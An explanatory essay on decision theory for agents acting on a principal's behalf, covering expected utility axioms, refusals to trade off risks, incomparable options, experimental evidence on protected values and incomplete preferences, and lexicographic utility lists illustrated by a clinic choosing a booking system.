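# Acting for a principal whose preferences no single utility function can represent: absolute priorities and incomplete preferences

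## What it means to represent a principal by one utility function

Decision theory is the study of how a person's preferences and beliefs ought to fit together and what they imply for choice. Its central tool is the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision. An option's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome if the option is chosen. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, a rational person prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

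A principal is a person or body for whom someone or something else, the agent, acts. The agent might be a fund manager or a computer program that orders a hospital's supplies. (Decision theorists also use "agent" for anybody who deliberates and acts.) An agent does its job well when its choices serve the principal's preferences. A natural way to check this is to write down a utility function for the principal and calculate the expected utility of the agent's choices. That works only if a utility function can represent the principal's preferences, which is not true of all preferences.

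### Preferences over lotteries

An agent rarely gets to choose between certain outcomes. Its options are usually what decision theorists call lotteries, meaning options described by their possible outcomes and the probability of each. Taking a train that arrives on time nine days in ten is a lottery, and a certain outcome is a lottery with one possible outcome, which has probability 1. Two lotteries X and Y can be combined into a new lottery, called a mixture, by tossing a weighted coin and taking X on heads and Y on tails.

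A preference relation is the set of the principal's judgements of the form "X is at least as good as Y". The other comparisons follow from these. X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but not the reverse. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

Some papers shorten this definition. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) counts X as better than Y whenever Y is not at least as good as X. This is harmless there because the paper assumes at that point that the decision-maker can compare every pair of options. If the decision-maker cannot compare X and Y, however, the shorter definition makes each better than the other. A programmer who used it in an agent for a principal who cannot compare some options would build that contradiction into the agent.

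### The four axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 work on game theory, identified the preference relations that a utility function can stand for. They are the ones that satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
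- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

The theorem is an "if and only if". Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The principal's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where

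EU(X) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that X gives to the outcomes o₁ to oₙ.

The proof uses each axiom for a separate purpose. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so that there is a best one and a worst one. If the principal finds all outcomes equally good, a constant function will do. Otherwise, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome o in between, continuity implies that there is some probability p at which the principal finds o exactly as good as a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise, and we define u(o) as p.

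Independence then implies that if we replace each prize in a lottery with the best-or-worst lottery that matches it, the principal will find the result exactly as good as the original. After every prize is replaced, the only possible outcomes are the best and the worst, and the total chance of the best one is the sum in the formula above. The principal prefers whichever of these lotteries has the larger chance of the best outcome, so ranking by expected utility is the same as ranking by that chance.

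The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok has utility 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. In general, a function u′ represents the same preferences as u exactly when u′ = a·u + b with a positive. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratio between two gaps stays the same on every such scale, so Bangkok is always three times as far above Amsterdam as it is below Cardiff.

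Numbers that record only the order of a principal's preferences cannot rank lotteries by their averages. Suppose one even-chance lottery has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery ranks higher. But replacing 5 with 10 keeps the prizes in the same order and raises the second lottery's average to 5, so the second now ranks higher. To act for a principal under risk, an agent needs the sizes of the gaps between prizes as well as their order, and continuity makes those gaps measurable.

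Because the unit is conventional, two people's utilities also do not share a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers may have identical functions even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. This matters when the principal is a group, because adding the receptionists' function to the doctors' function requires a common unit, which the theorem does not supply.

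The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to independence. The organisers will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure $2400 in the first choice and the chance of $2500 in the second. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence the preference should not switch. Such preferences need a different repair from a refusal to trade or an inability to rank, because a principal can have either of those and still respect independence.

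### Judging an agent by expected utility

The theorem is attractive to anyone who has to evaluate an agent. If the principal satisfies the axioms, the best option for that principal is the one with the highest expected utility, and an evaluator can calculate how far any other option falls short. Shakerinava and colleagues list the reliable comparison of suboptimal policies among the theory's advantages. Evaluators need such comparisons because real agents are seldom optimal.

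AI researchers have largely built their agents this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) traces how they adopted expected utility from economics. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving feedback, the reward function serves as a utility function. In an image classifier, the negative of the loss function serves as one.

Naudé also addresses the well-known objection that people in experiments often violate the theory. He replies that AI agents are not people and fit economists' assumptions better than people do. That may be so, but when an agent acts for somebody else, the principal's preferences have to satisfy the axioms. An agent that maximises the expected value of some function satisfies them automatically, even if that function misdescribes the principal.

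Because the theorem holds in both directions, a principal who violates any of the axioms has no such function. One can still score an agent with a utility function, but the score will measure agreement with a ranking that the principal does not hold. Anyone who scores an agent by expected utility, as some benchmarks for AI agents do, therefore assumes that the principal's preferences satisfy all the axioms.

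### Refusing to trade, and being unable to rank

Many people say they would refuse a gamble that brings death with some probability and $10 otherwise, however small the probability of death. If they mean it, their preferences violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues give a general form of the argument. Suppose a principal will accept no chance at all of some disaster, and prefers one safe option, X, to another, Y. Now consider a gamble that yields the disaster with some probability and X otherwise. If that probability is above zero, the principal considers the gamble worse than Y. If it is zero, the gamble is just X, which the principal prefers to Y. Continuity requires some probability at which the gamble is exactly as good as Y, and here there is none.

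The standard reply is that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, and so accept a tiny risk of death for a modest gain. This is a good reason not to take such claims at face value, but it does not show that nobody ever refuses to trade. A principal may well refuse to trade off one risk but not another.

Such a refusal usually reflects a lexicographic preference, in which the principal ranks options by one attribute first and considers the others only when options tie exactly on the first. A dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The philosopher James Griffin speaks of "trumping" when any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another, and he classes it as a form of incommensurability. That label can mislead an agent, because a principal with a purely lexicographic preference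 can still rank every pair of options and lacks only a rate for trading the first attribute against the others.

In the other kind of failure, the ranking has gaps. A patient choosing between a treatment that offers twenty more years at 70 percent quality of life and one that offers fifteen at 90 percent may understand both offers and still not regard either as at least as good as the other. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options.

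Whether completeness can fail depends partly on what one means by preference. Some economists identify preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic, because the patient will end up with one treatment or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and a person can lack such a judgement. The difference matters for an agent that studies a principal's past decisions, because it will find a choice even when the principal had no preference and simply had to pick.

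Many philosophers add that such gaps are not irrational, since rationality governs the judgements people have and does not require them to judge everything. The more common requirement, which is weaker than completeness, is that the gaps can be filled in some way that respects the other requirements of rationality, especially transitivity.

### Equally good, incomparable, or unknown to the agent

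When a principal does not identify either of two options as better, an agent can easily draw the wrong conclusion. The options may be equally good, in which case the agent can toss a coin, or they may be incomparable. The principal may also rank one above the other without the agent knowing which.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish equality from incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one. To many people the improved legal career still does not seem better, so the two careers were not equally good.

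This argument rules out equality but not ignorance, since someone who does not know which career is better may be just as unsure after a small pay rise in one of them. To tell ignorance from incomparability, the agent has to determine whether the principal has a ranking. If so, questions or further observation can in principle reveal it, and the agent is uncertain which utility function is right. Otherwise, more questions will not uncover a ranking, though they may press the principal into inventing an answer.

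Philosophers disagree about how to explain cases like Raz's. John Broome and others hold that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate which of two careers is better. Ruth Chang holds that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, and says Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "incommensurable" for any pair in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good, and keeps "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation holds. The broader notion is the useful one for someone building an agent. Options on a par are incomparable in the sense defined earlier, because neither is at least as good as the other. Vague cases are harder to classify, but they also leave the agent without a definite ranking to act on.

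### A clinic chooses a booking system

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to choose its new appointment-booking system from five candidates. Each has a score for staff time and a score for patient waiting, with higher scores meaning more staff time saved and shorter waits. Each also has a yearly probability that patients' records leak.

| System | Staff time | Patient waiting | Yearly probability of a leak |
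|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.0020 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 0.0020 |
| B-minus | 4 | 7 | 0.0020 |
| C | 7 | 5.9 | 0.0020 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.0019 |

The clinic is the principal. It will accept no added risk of a leak for any gain in staff time or waiting, so it ranks D above the other four systems, although D scores lowest on both scales and its advantage is one fewer leak in ten thousand years of operation. The clinic also cannot weigh staff time against waiting. Its managers have the figures and have discussed them, but they still have no view on how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Among the four systems with the same leak probability, they therefore rank only one pair, placing B above B-minus because B scores higher on both scales.

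The clinic's preferences violate continuity. The clinic ranks D above B and B above B-minus. A mixture that gives D with probability p and B-minus otherwise has a leak probability of 0.0020 − 0.0001p, so it beats B whenever p is above zero. At p = 0 the mixture is B-minus, which loses to B.

System A is five points ahead on staff time, and system B is four points ahead on waiting. The clinic regards neither as at least as good as the other, so its preferences are incomplete.

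B-minus serves the same purpose as the small pay rise in Raz's example, except that it makes an option slightly worse instead of slightly better. If A and B were equally good, A would have to be better than B-minus, because B-minus is worse than B. But the clinic does not prefer A to B-minus, which still beats A on waiting by seven points to four. An agent would therefore be wrong about the clinic if it treated A and B as tied, or if it kept asking the managers which of the two they really prefer.

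## How to tell which assumption fails, and how often people's preferences fail it

It was easy to tell which assumptions the clinic's preferences fail because the example stated those preferences in full. Someone who builds an agent for a real principal has to infer the principal's preferences from questions and past choices. It helps to test continuity before completeness. An attribute with absolute priority settles every comparison in which the options differ on it, so gaps in the ranking appear only among options that tie on it. The clinic ranks D above A, but it cannot rank A and B, and this gap appears only because those two systems have the same probability of a leak.

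### Asking about smaller and smaller risks

An agent can test continuity by asking whether the principal would accept any probability of the forbidden outcome, however small, in return for a gain. The clinic prefers B to B-minus when both have a leak probability of 0.0020. The agent could ask the managers whether they would still take B if it added one in a thousand to that probability, then one in 100,000, then one in ten million. If they accept any of these increases, a leak has a finite weight for them, though perhaps a very large one. If they would refuse every increase, however small, continuity fails.

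This test can refute a claim of absolute priority but cannot confirm it, because nobody can ask about every probability. If the managers refuse an added risk of one in ten million, we learn only that they consider a leak at least ten million times as bad as the step from B-minus to B is good, which a utility function can express.

The difference may not matter for a particular decision. D's advantage over A is one leak in ten thousand years. If a leak is ten million times as bad as the step from B-minus to B is good, the clinic should choose D unless the step from D to A is worth more than a thousand of those smaller steps. So a builder needs to ask only about risks as small as the differences the agent will face.

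A small risk in each decision can add up to a large one when the agent makes many decisions. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. An agent that takes a one-in-ten-million risk a million times has roughly a 10 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. The agent should also tell the principal this cumulative figure, since the principal may accept the single risk but refuse the policy.

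### How people respond when the risk is small

Psychologists call a value protected when a person says that no benefit would justify sacrificing it. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) reports five studies of such values. People who resisted a trade also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, that their own part in it mattered and that they had a moral obligation. They tended to be angry at the idea of trading and to deny that any trade was necessary. These tendencies went together even when subjects could not tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so a wish to display commitment cannot be the whole explanation.

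Baron and Spranca propose that protected values come from rules about actions. That makes them hard to model as lexicographic preferences, which rank outcomes. A person may refuse ever to cut down an old forest but be unwilling to spend much on preventing forest fires. An agent that gave the survival of forests absolute priority would spend this person's whole budget on fire prevention.

The evidence on whether protected values concern only one's own harmful acts is mixed. Baron and Leshner cite earlier work in which people with protected values were especially unwilling to cause harm to prevent greater harm. But in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that, in environmental scenarios, protected values more often went with a duty to act than with a prohibition. People with strong protected values also chose the same way whether the outcomes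 were described positively or negatively, while people with few protected values did not. A builder should therefore ask the principal about both harms the agent might cause and harms it might fail to prevent.

Baron and Leshner's sixth experiment comes closest to a test of continuity. They asked 49 people to imagine being an official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species, and the benefits ranged from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pairing of a harm with a benefit, subjects rated sixteen combinations of probabilities. They then said whether the wheat would be acceptable if the probability of harm were low enough, acceptable only if there were no harm, or unacceptable even without harm. Baron and Leshner counted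 the second answer and the rarer third answer as protected values. Their strict definition also required the subject to call the risk immoral.

The table gives the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of harm | No protected value | Protected value | Strict protected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% | 38.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
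| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% | 16.7% |

In 43 percent of the protected cases, people had approved a small risk of the same harm about which they later gave an absolute answer. Some people also give that answer readily: in 11 percent of cases they gave it about the stomach ache. But in the other 57 percent of protected cases, people did not approve even the smallest risk, and these may include some true refusals to trade. The strict column is based on only twelve people.

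The people who accepted may have treated one in ten million as zero, in which case they misjudged the probability and did not trade anything away. Baron and Leshner raise this possibility, and their seventh experiment, with 52 people, varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Subjects considered 1, 5, 25 or 125 occurrences of harms such as the extinction of a species or the felling of a square mile of rainforest. People with protected values accepted more often when there were fewer occurrences, and they were about as sensitive to the amount as they were for values they did not protect. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can't easily explain that. For protected values, the order of the questions also mattered. Subjects who rated the risks first accepted action at an average rate of 36 percent, against 18 percent for those first asked what they would never allow. An interviewer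 who starts by asking for absolute limits will therefore probably hear more refusals afterwards.

Arguing with people about their limits has a smaller effect. In the first experiment, 50 students judged thirteen actions, and 57 percent of their answers were absolute. In about half of these cases, the students could think of a benefit that might justify the action, yet they changed only 10 percent of their absolute answers. In a later experiment with 63 people, the share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent on the items where they had to look for counterexamples and stayed about the same on the rest.

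People can also hold several protected values at once, but at most one attribute can come first in a lexicographic ranking. Baron and Leshner made two protected values conflict by asking 52 people which of two government programmes they would cut. In 66 percent of the conflicts, subjects thought that neither cut would be morally wrong, and in 23 percent they said that such choices can always be avoided. An agent may well face an unavoidable choice of this kind, so a principal with two absolute limits needs to say which takes precedence.

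Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems a little too dismissive, given how many people still refused at one in ten million. However, all of these questions were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of their answers.

### Refusing the question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied a related reaction to what they call taboo trade-offs. They defined a sacred value, according to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance that precludes comparisons". When Tetlock's group proposed exchanging such values for money, participants responded with moral outrage and attempts at moral cleansing.

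The definition covers two failures that an agent needs to distinguish. Treating a value as infinitely important violates only continuity, while refusing to compare it with anything else violates completeness. When a person rejects a trade, the agent can ask whether keeping things as they are would be better. A clear yes suggests that the person treats the value as infinitely important.

The wording of the offer also matters. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a trade as taboo when asked to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. A principal who is offended by a price may be willing to discuss a probability, which is a reason to test continuity with risks.

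When surveys try to put a money value on the environment, many people refuse to name any sum they would accept for a loss, as Lim and Baron (1997) note in *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*. They gave questionnaires to 58 Malaysian, 90 Singaporean and 66 American students and found the typical properties of protected values in all three groups, although the groups did not protect the same values.

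Someone who refuses to put a price on a forest might never trade it for money, might be unable to compare the two, or might object to the survey. Survey designers call such answers "protest responses" and try to avoid them, for example by offering a fixed sum and asking for a yes or no, because one respondent who puts an infinite value on the forest makes the average infinite. But a number is not always more informative than a refusal. Baron (1997) warns in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often give figures that ignore how much of the good is at stake, and that some of their judgements are really moral opinions about actions.

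### The small-improvement test

Once the agent knows which attribute, if any, comes first, it can hold that attribute fixed and test completeness with a small improvement, like the pay rise in Raz's example. When the clinic's managers rank neither A nor B-minus above the other, the agent improves B-minus to B and asks again. The managers still rank neither A nor B above the other, so A and B-minus were not equally good.

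The improvement has to be large enough for the principal to notice and want. If it is too small to notice, a person who regards the original options as equal may not see that it breaks the tie. The improvement also must not change the attribute that comes first. Lowering B's leak probability even slightly would decide the choice, and the agent would learn nothing about staff time and waiting.

An agent can measure the size of the gap by trying larger improvements. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) measures it in money, as the width of the range of sure amounts that a person ranks neither above nor below a lottery. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss for $100 to any sure sum under $35, prefers any sure sum over $45 to the coin toss, and cannot rank the sums in between against the toss. The range is then $10 wide. For a person with complete preferences the width is zero,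 because exactly one sure amount is as good as the lottery and every other amount is better or worse. In the clinic's case, the agent could keep raising B's waiting score, or its staff-time score, until the managers preferred B to A.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

A principal who passes the small-improvement test without ranking the options might still have a preference and not know it. The managers may never have worked with a system that saves as much staff time as A does. If so, a trial should help, and if several trials all led them to the same system, it would be reasonable to conclude that they hadn't known their own preference. If they already understand both systems and more information changes nothing, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

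Asking what the principal would choose, as well as which option is better, also helps. Someone who is unsure which option is better can still choose if they can estimate how likely each answer is and how much is at stake in each. If the options come out exactly even, a small improvement to one of them settles the choice. A person who still cannot choose after several different improvements therefore lacks more than information.

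Broome holds that "better" is vague, so "A is better than B" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Chang holds that the options may be on a par, in which case "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both false. One could ask the managers whether they would call "A is better than B" false or hesitate to call it even that. This is a subtle question to ask the managers of a busy clinic, and either answer would be weak evidence.

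Chang also argues that such options are comparable. Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, ending with Michelangelo. If a small improvement cannot make a sculptor who is comparable to Mozart incomparable to him, then Michelangelo must be comparable to Mozart too, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Someone who attributes these cases to vagueness can reply that arguments by small steps are unreliable for any vague word. For example, removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing enough of them does.

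An agent mainly needs to tell ignorance apart from the other two. If "better" is vague, the clinic's board can adopt a rule, such as counting one point of waiting as equal to one point of staff time, without getting anything wrong. But if the managers are ignorant, that rule might be a mistake, and they would do better to spend a month on a trial.

### Whether choices can reveal indecision

All of these tests rely on asking the principal. Many agents see only what the principal chooses, and economists disagree about how much one can learn from choices alone.

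In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed to tell indecision from indifference by looking at how a person compares the two options with others. Two options are equally good for a person if they are interchangeable in every other comparison. Karni and Vierø equivalently define two options as equally good when everything the person prefers to one, the person also prefers to the other. A and B-minus fail this condition because the clinic prefers B to B-minus but does not prefer B to A. An observer might see the clinic always take B over B-minus, sometimes take A over B, and sometimes take B-minus over A, which someone who treated A and B-minus as equal would not do.

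Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, states that choice behaviour cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose a person chooses x over y, and someone then offers him a small bribe to switch. If he accepts, an observer who equates preference with choice concludes that he prefers y with the bribe to x. If he refuses, the observer concludes that he prefers x. The observer records a ranking in both cases, so incomparability seems never to occur. Bewley himself holds that preferences explain only some choices. He therefore looks for evidence of incomplete preferences mainly in people's reluctance to leave the status quo.

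Eliaz and Ok's method works, but it needs many choices and an assumption about why they vary. If a clinic always settled its deadlocks in favour of shorter waits, it would choose B over A every time, and an observer could not tell that the managers had no ranking. Varied choices are ambiguous as well. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that in many experiments people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. Some of that variation may reflect indecision, and some carelessness or a change of mind.

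### How often people cannot rank their options

Experimenters have tried to get around the problem by giving people an alternative to choosing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries and sure amounts at a small cost. A person who considers two options equally good has no reason to pay for a delay. They concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people paid because they could not compare the options, but someone who expected to know which option they preferred by the next session might also have paid.

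Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants made choices inconsistent with preferences that are complete and satisfy Certainty Independence. Certainty Independence is a restricted form of independence that requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. Either completeness or Certainty Independence could be false, so the result doesn't show that half of people have incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second task to separate the two explanations.

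*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 2022) compared subjects who had to choose with subjects who could defer. Most of those who sometimes deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring, and much less by choosing inconsistently. A model with incomplete but transitive preferences, in which a person chooses an option only if it beats all the others, explained most of these subjects' behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. There was also some evidence that subjects who had to choose learned their own preferences as they went along, without receiving new information. At least some apparent indecision may therefore come from people not yet knowing their preferences, which they can learn with practice.

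The largest of these experiments is in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), which recruited more than 1,300 people online. Subjects compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on a certain future date. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. The experimenters used each subject's answers to estimate their preferences, then paid them according to the gamble the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Subjects could also say that two gambles were equally good, or that they did not know how to rank them. If they did not know, their answer was left out of the estimate, which gave them a reason to answer when they knew their preference and to hold back when they did not.

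In the main sample, 39 percent of subjects reported a gap in their preferences, meaning they said at least once that they could not rank a pair. They gave that answer in only about 3 percent of all comparisons, and subjects who ever gave it did so in about 7 percent of theirs. Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. Of the subjects who were sure of their probability estimate, 36 percent still reported a gap, against 43 percent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects the exact probability, the percentage reporting gaps stayed the same. The subjects seem to have been unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

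These gambles were about as simple as possible. In a version with more complex and ambiguous options, 76 percent reported at least one gap. A clinic weighing staff time against waiting probably faces choices more like those.

Nielsen and Rigotti also had subjects answer the same questions without the option to withhold a response. Violations of transitivity became far more common, and gaps and ties accounted for about a third of them. Between the two rounds, 95 percent of subjects reversed at least one clear preference, which Nielsen and Rigotti interpret as indirect evidence of incompleteness. That figure needs caution because a single slip counts, and a person who answers carelessly one time in twenty has a 92 percent chance of at least one slip in fifty questions. Stronger evidence is that the reversals clustered on the questions other subjects had said they could not answer.

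Ties are also more common than a builder might assume. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let people select several options at once in choices without risk. Stable preferences, possibly with ties or gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60 percent of subjects well. The preferences inferred for these subjects typically included real ties.

### What a builder can infer

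A stated "never" is weak evidence of a lexicographic preference. In the wheat experiment, people declined to approve the smallest risk in 57 percent of the cases where they gave an absolute answer and in about 15 percent of the others. A principal who says "never" is therefore much more likely to refuse tiny risks, but an enormous finite weight would produce the same refusals. The agent should record the smallest probability that the principal has actually refused and the gain on offer at the time. Until it has asked about smaller risks, it should respect the limit as stated, because crossing a real one may be irreversible.

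Hesitation is weak evidence of incomparability, because it can also come from a tie, ignorance or tiredness. The agent can offer "equally good" and "I can't say" as separate answers, improve one option slightly to see whether that breaks a tie, and then supply any information the principal lacks. If the principal still gives no ranking, incomparability is the most plausible explanation.

A quick answer does not prove that the principal has a ranking either, particularly if the principal had to pick one option, as people often must when developers collect human choices to train AI systems. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking of people's well-being always involves a value judgement. If the clinic's agent makes its managers pick between A and B and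 then records the answer as their preference, it has made such a judgement without telling them.

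## Representing a refusal to trade: ordered lists of utilities

The clinic's preferences fail both continuity and completeness, and the two failures are easier to repair one at a time. Suppose the clinic's board fills the gaps in its preferences by counting one point of waiting as equal to one point of staff time. System A then has 14 points, B has 13, C has 12.9, B-minus has 11 and D has 3. The clinic can now rank every pair of systems. It prefers the one with the lower probability of a leak, and if those probabilities are equal, it prefers the one with more points. Its preferences now satisfy every axiom except continuity.

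### Why one number is not enough

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no formula can turn a leak probability and a points total into a single number that ranks every possible system as the clinic does. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the argument.

Suppose such a formula, u, exists, and let a system's safety be its probability of getting through a year without a leak. At each level of safety s, the clinic prefers a system with 2 points to one with 1, so u(s, 2) is greater than u(s, 1), and the numbers between them form an interval. At any higher level of safety t, the clinic prefers even a 1-point system to the 2-point system at s, so u(t, 1) is greater than u(s, 2). The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, which means that no two levels of safety have overlapping intervals.

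Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction made of two whole numbers. If we pick one from each interval, we get a different fraction for each level of safety. But a numbered list can include every fraction, while no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore more levels of safety than fractions, so the formula cannot exist.

The argument depends on a continuous range of safety levels. Dean also shows that a utility function always exists if one can list the options. One goes down the list and gives each new option a number that fits among those already assigned, which is always possible because there is another real number between any two. An agent that considers only probabilities that are fractions could assign utilities to all its options this way. Debreu's result might therefore seem to have no bearing on real agents.

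With lotteries, however, each lottery's utility must also equal the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, which can be impossible with only three prizes. Let the prizes be system A, system B and a guaranteed leak, and consider the mixtures that give the leak with probability ε and system A otherwise. The clinic prefers A to B, but it prefers B to every mixture in which ε is above zero, so no mixture is exactly as good as B, although averaging would require one to be.

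Suppose a function u nevertheless ranked these mixtures correctly by expected utility. Since u(A) is greater than u(B), the mixture's expected utility, (1 − ε)·u(A) + ε·u(leak), would also be greater than u(B) for small enough ε. The agent would then choose a mixture that the clinic considers worse than B. This happens even if ε is restricted to fractions, so being able to list the options does not help.

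### When a large penalty works

Many builders would simply subtract a large penalty for leaks:

score = staff time + waiting − penalty × leak probability

For any finite menu, some penalty makes this score agree with the clinic. D has 11 fewer points than A and a leak probability 0.0001 lower, so D beats A only if the penalty exceeds 11/0.0001 = 110,000. Any such penalty also puts D ahead of the other three systems, which have the same leak probability as A and fewer points. If D's leak probability were only 0.00001 lower than A's, the penalty would have to exceed 1.1 million.

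| Penalty | Score of A | Score of D, leak probability 0.0019 | Score of D, leak probability 0.00199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −86 | −92 | −96.5 |
| 200,000 | −386 | −377 | −395 |
| 2,000,000 | −3,986 | −3,797 | −3,977 |

No finite penalty makes safer systems score higher on every menu. Whatever penalty the builder picks, A still outscores a system with 11 fewer points whose leak probability is lower by less than 11 divided by the penalty. A very large penalty causes a different problem, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With a penalty of 10¹⁸ and standard double-precision arithmetic, B and C receive the same score, because rounding removes the tenth-of-a-point difference between them.

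A menu can also be infinite in ordinary situations. Suppose a supplier offers a system with a dial that the clinic can set anywhere from 0 to 1. At setting x, the system has 3 + 11x points and a leak probability of 0.0019 + 0.0001x². The clinic wants the dial at 0. An agent with a penalty of 200,000 sets it at 0.275, because close to 0 the points rise much faster than the risk. An agent with a larger penalty sets the dial closer to 0, but never at exactly 0 if the penalty is finite.

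Even a penalty that leads the agent to the right choice can misrank the other options. With a penalty of 200,000, D correctly beats A. A lottery that gives D with probability 0.05 and B otherwise has a slightly lower leak probability than A, so the clinic prefers it. But the lottery scores −386.5, while A scores −386. An evaluator who used this score could therefore rank two imperfect agents in the wrong order.

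Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the effect of a penalty with a path-planning problem in which the direct route to a target passes through an unsafe region. An agent with a penalty cuts through part of that region, while an agent that minimises risk first and path length second goes around it. They also concede that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment. The clinic's choice between five systems is such a task, so a builder who knows that those five are the only options can reasonably use a penalty of 200,000.

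### Hausner's theorem

If an agent has to handle menus that nobody can foresee, it needs something other than a penalty. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. Take a finite set of outcomes. The principal's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is an ordered list of utility functions, u₁ to u_K, such that the principal ranks lotteries by comparing the lists

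(EU₁(X), EU₂(X), …, EU_K(X))

entry by entry. X is better than Y if X has the larger number in the first entry where the lists differ. If the lists are identical, X and Y are equally good. When K is 1, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

The clinic needs two functions. The safety function assigns −1 to any outcome with a leak and 0 to any other, so its expected value is minus the probability of a leak. The points function assigns the system's points. System A becomes (−0.0020, 14), B becomes (−0.0020, 13) and D becomes (−0.0019, 3). D has a higher safety entry than A, so the agent prefers D without comparing their points. A and B tie on safety, so the agent prefers A, which has more points. Every entry is still an expected value, so the agent can calculate with probabilities as it would for an ordinary principal.

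*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes how the economist John Chipman used such lists to represent investors' preferences. One investor minimises the probability of ruin, then maximises expected wealth among gambles for which that probability is equal. Another first maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth. Chipman suggested that this second pattern explains why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

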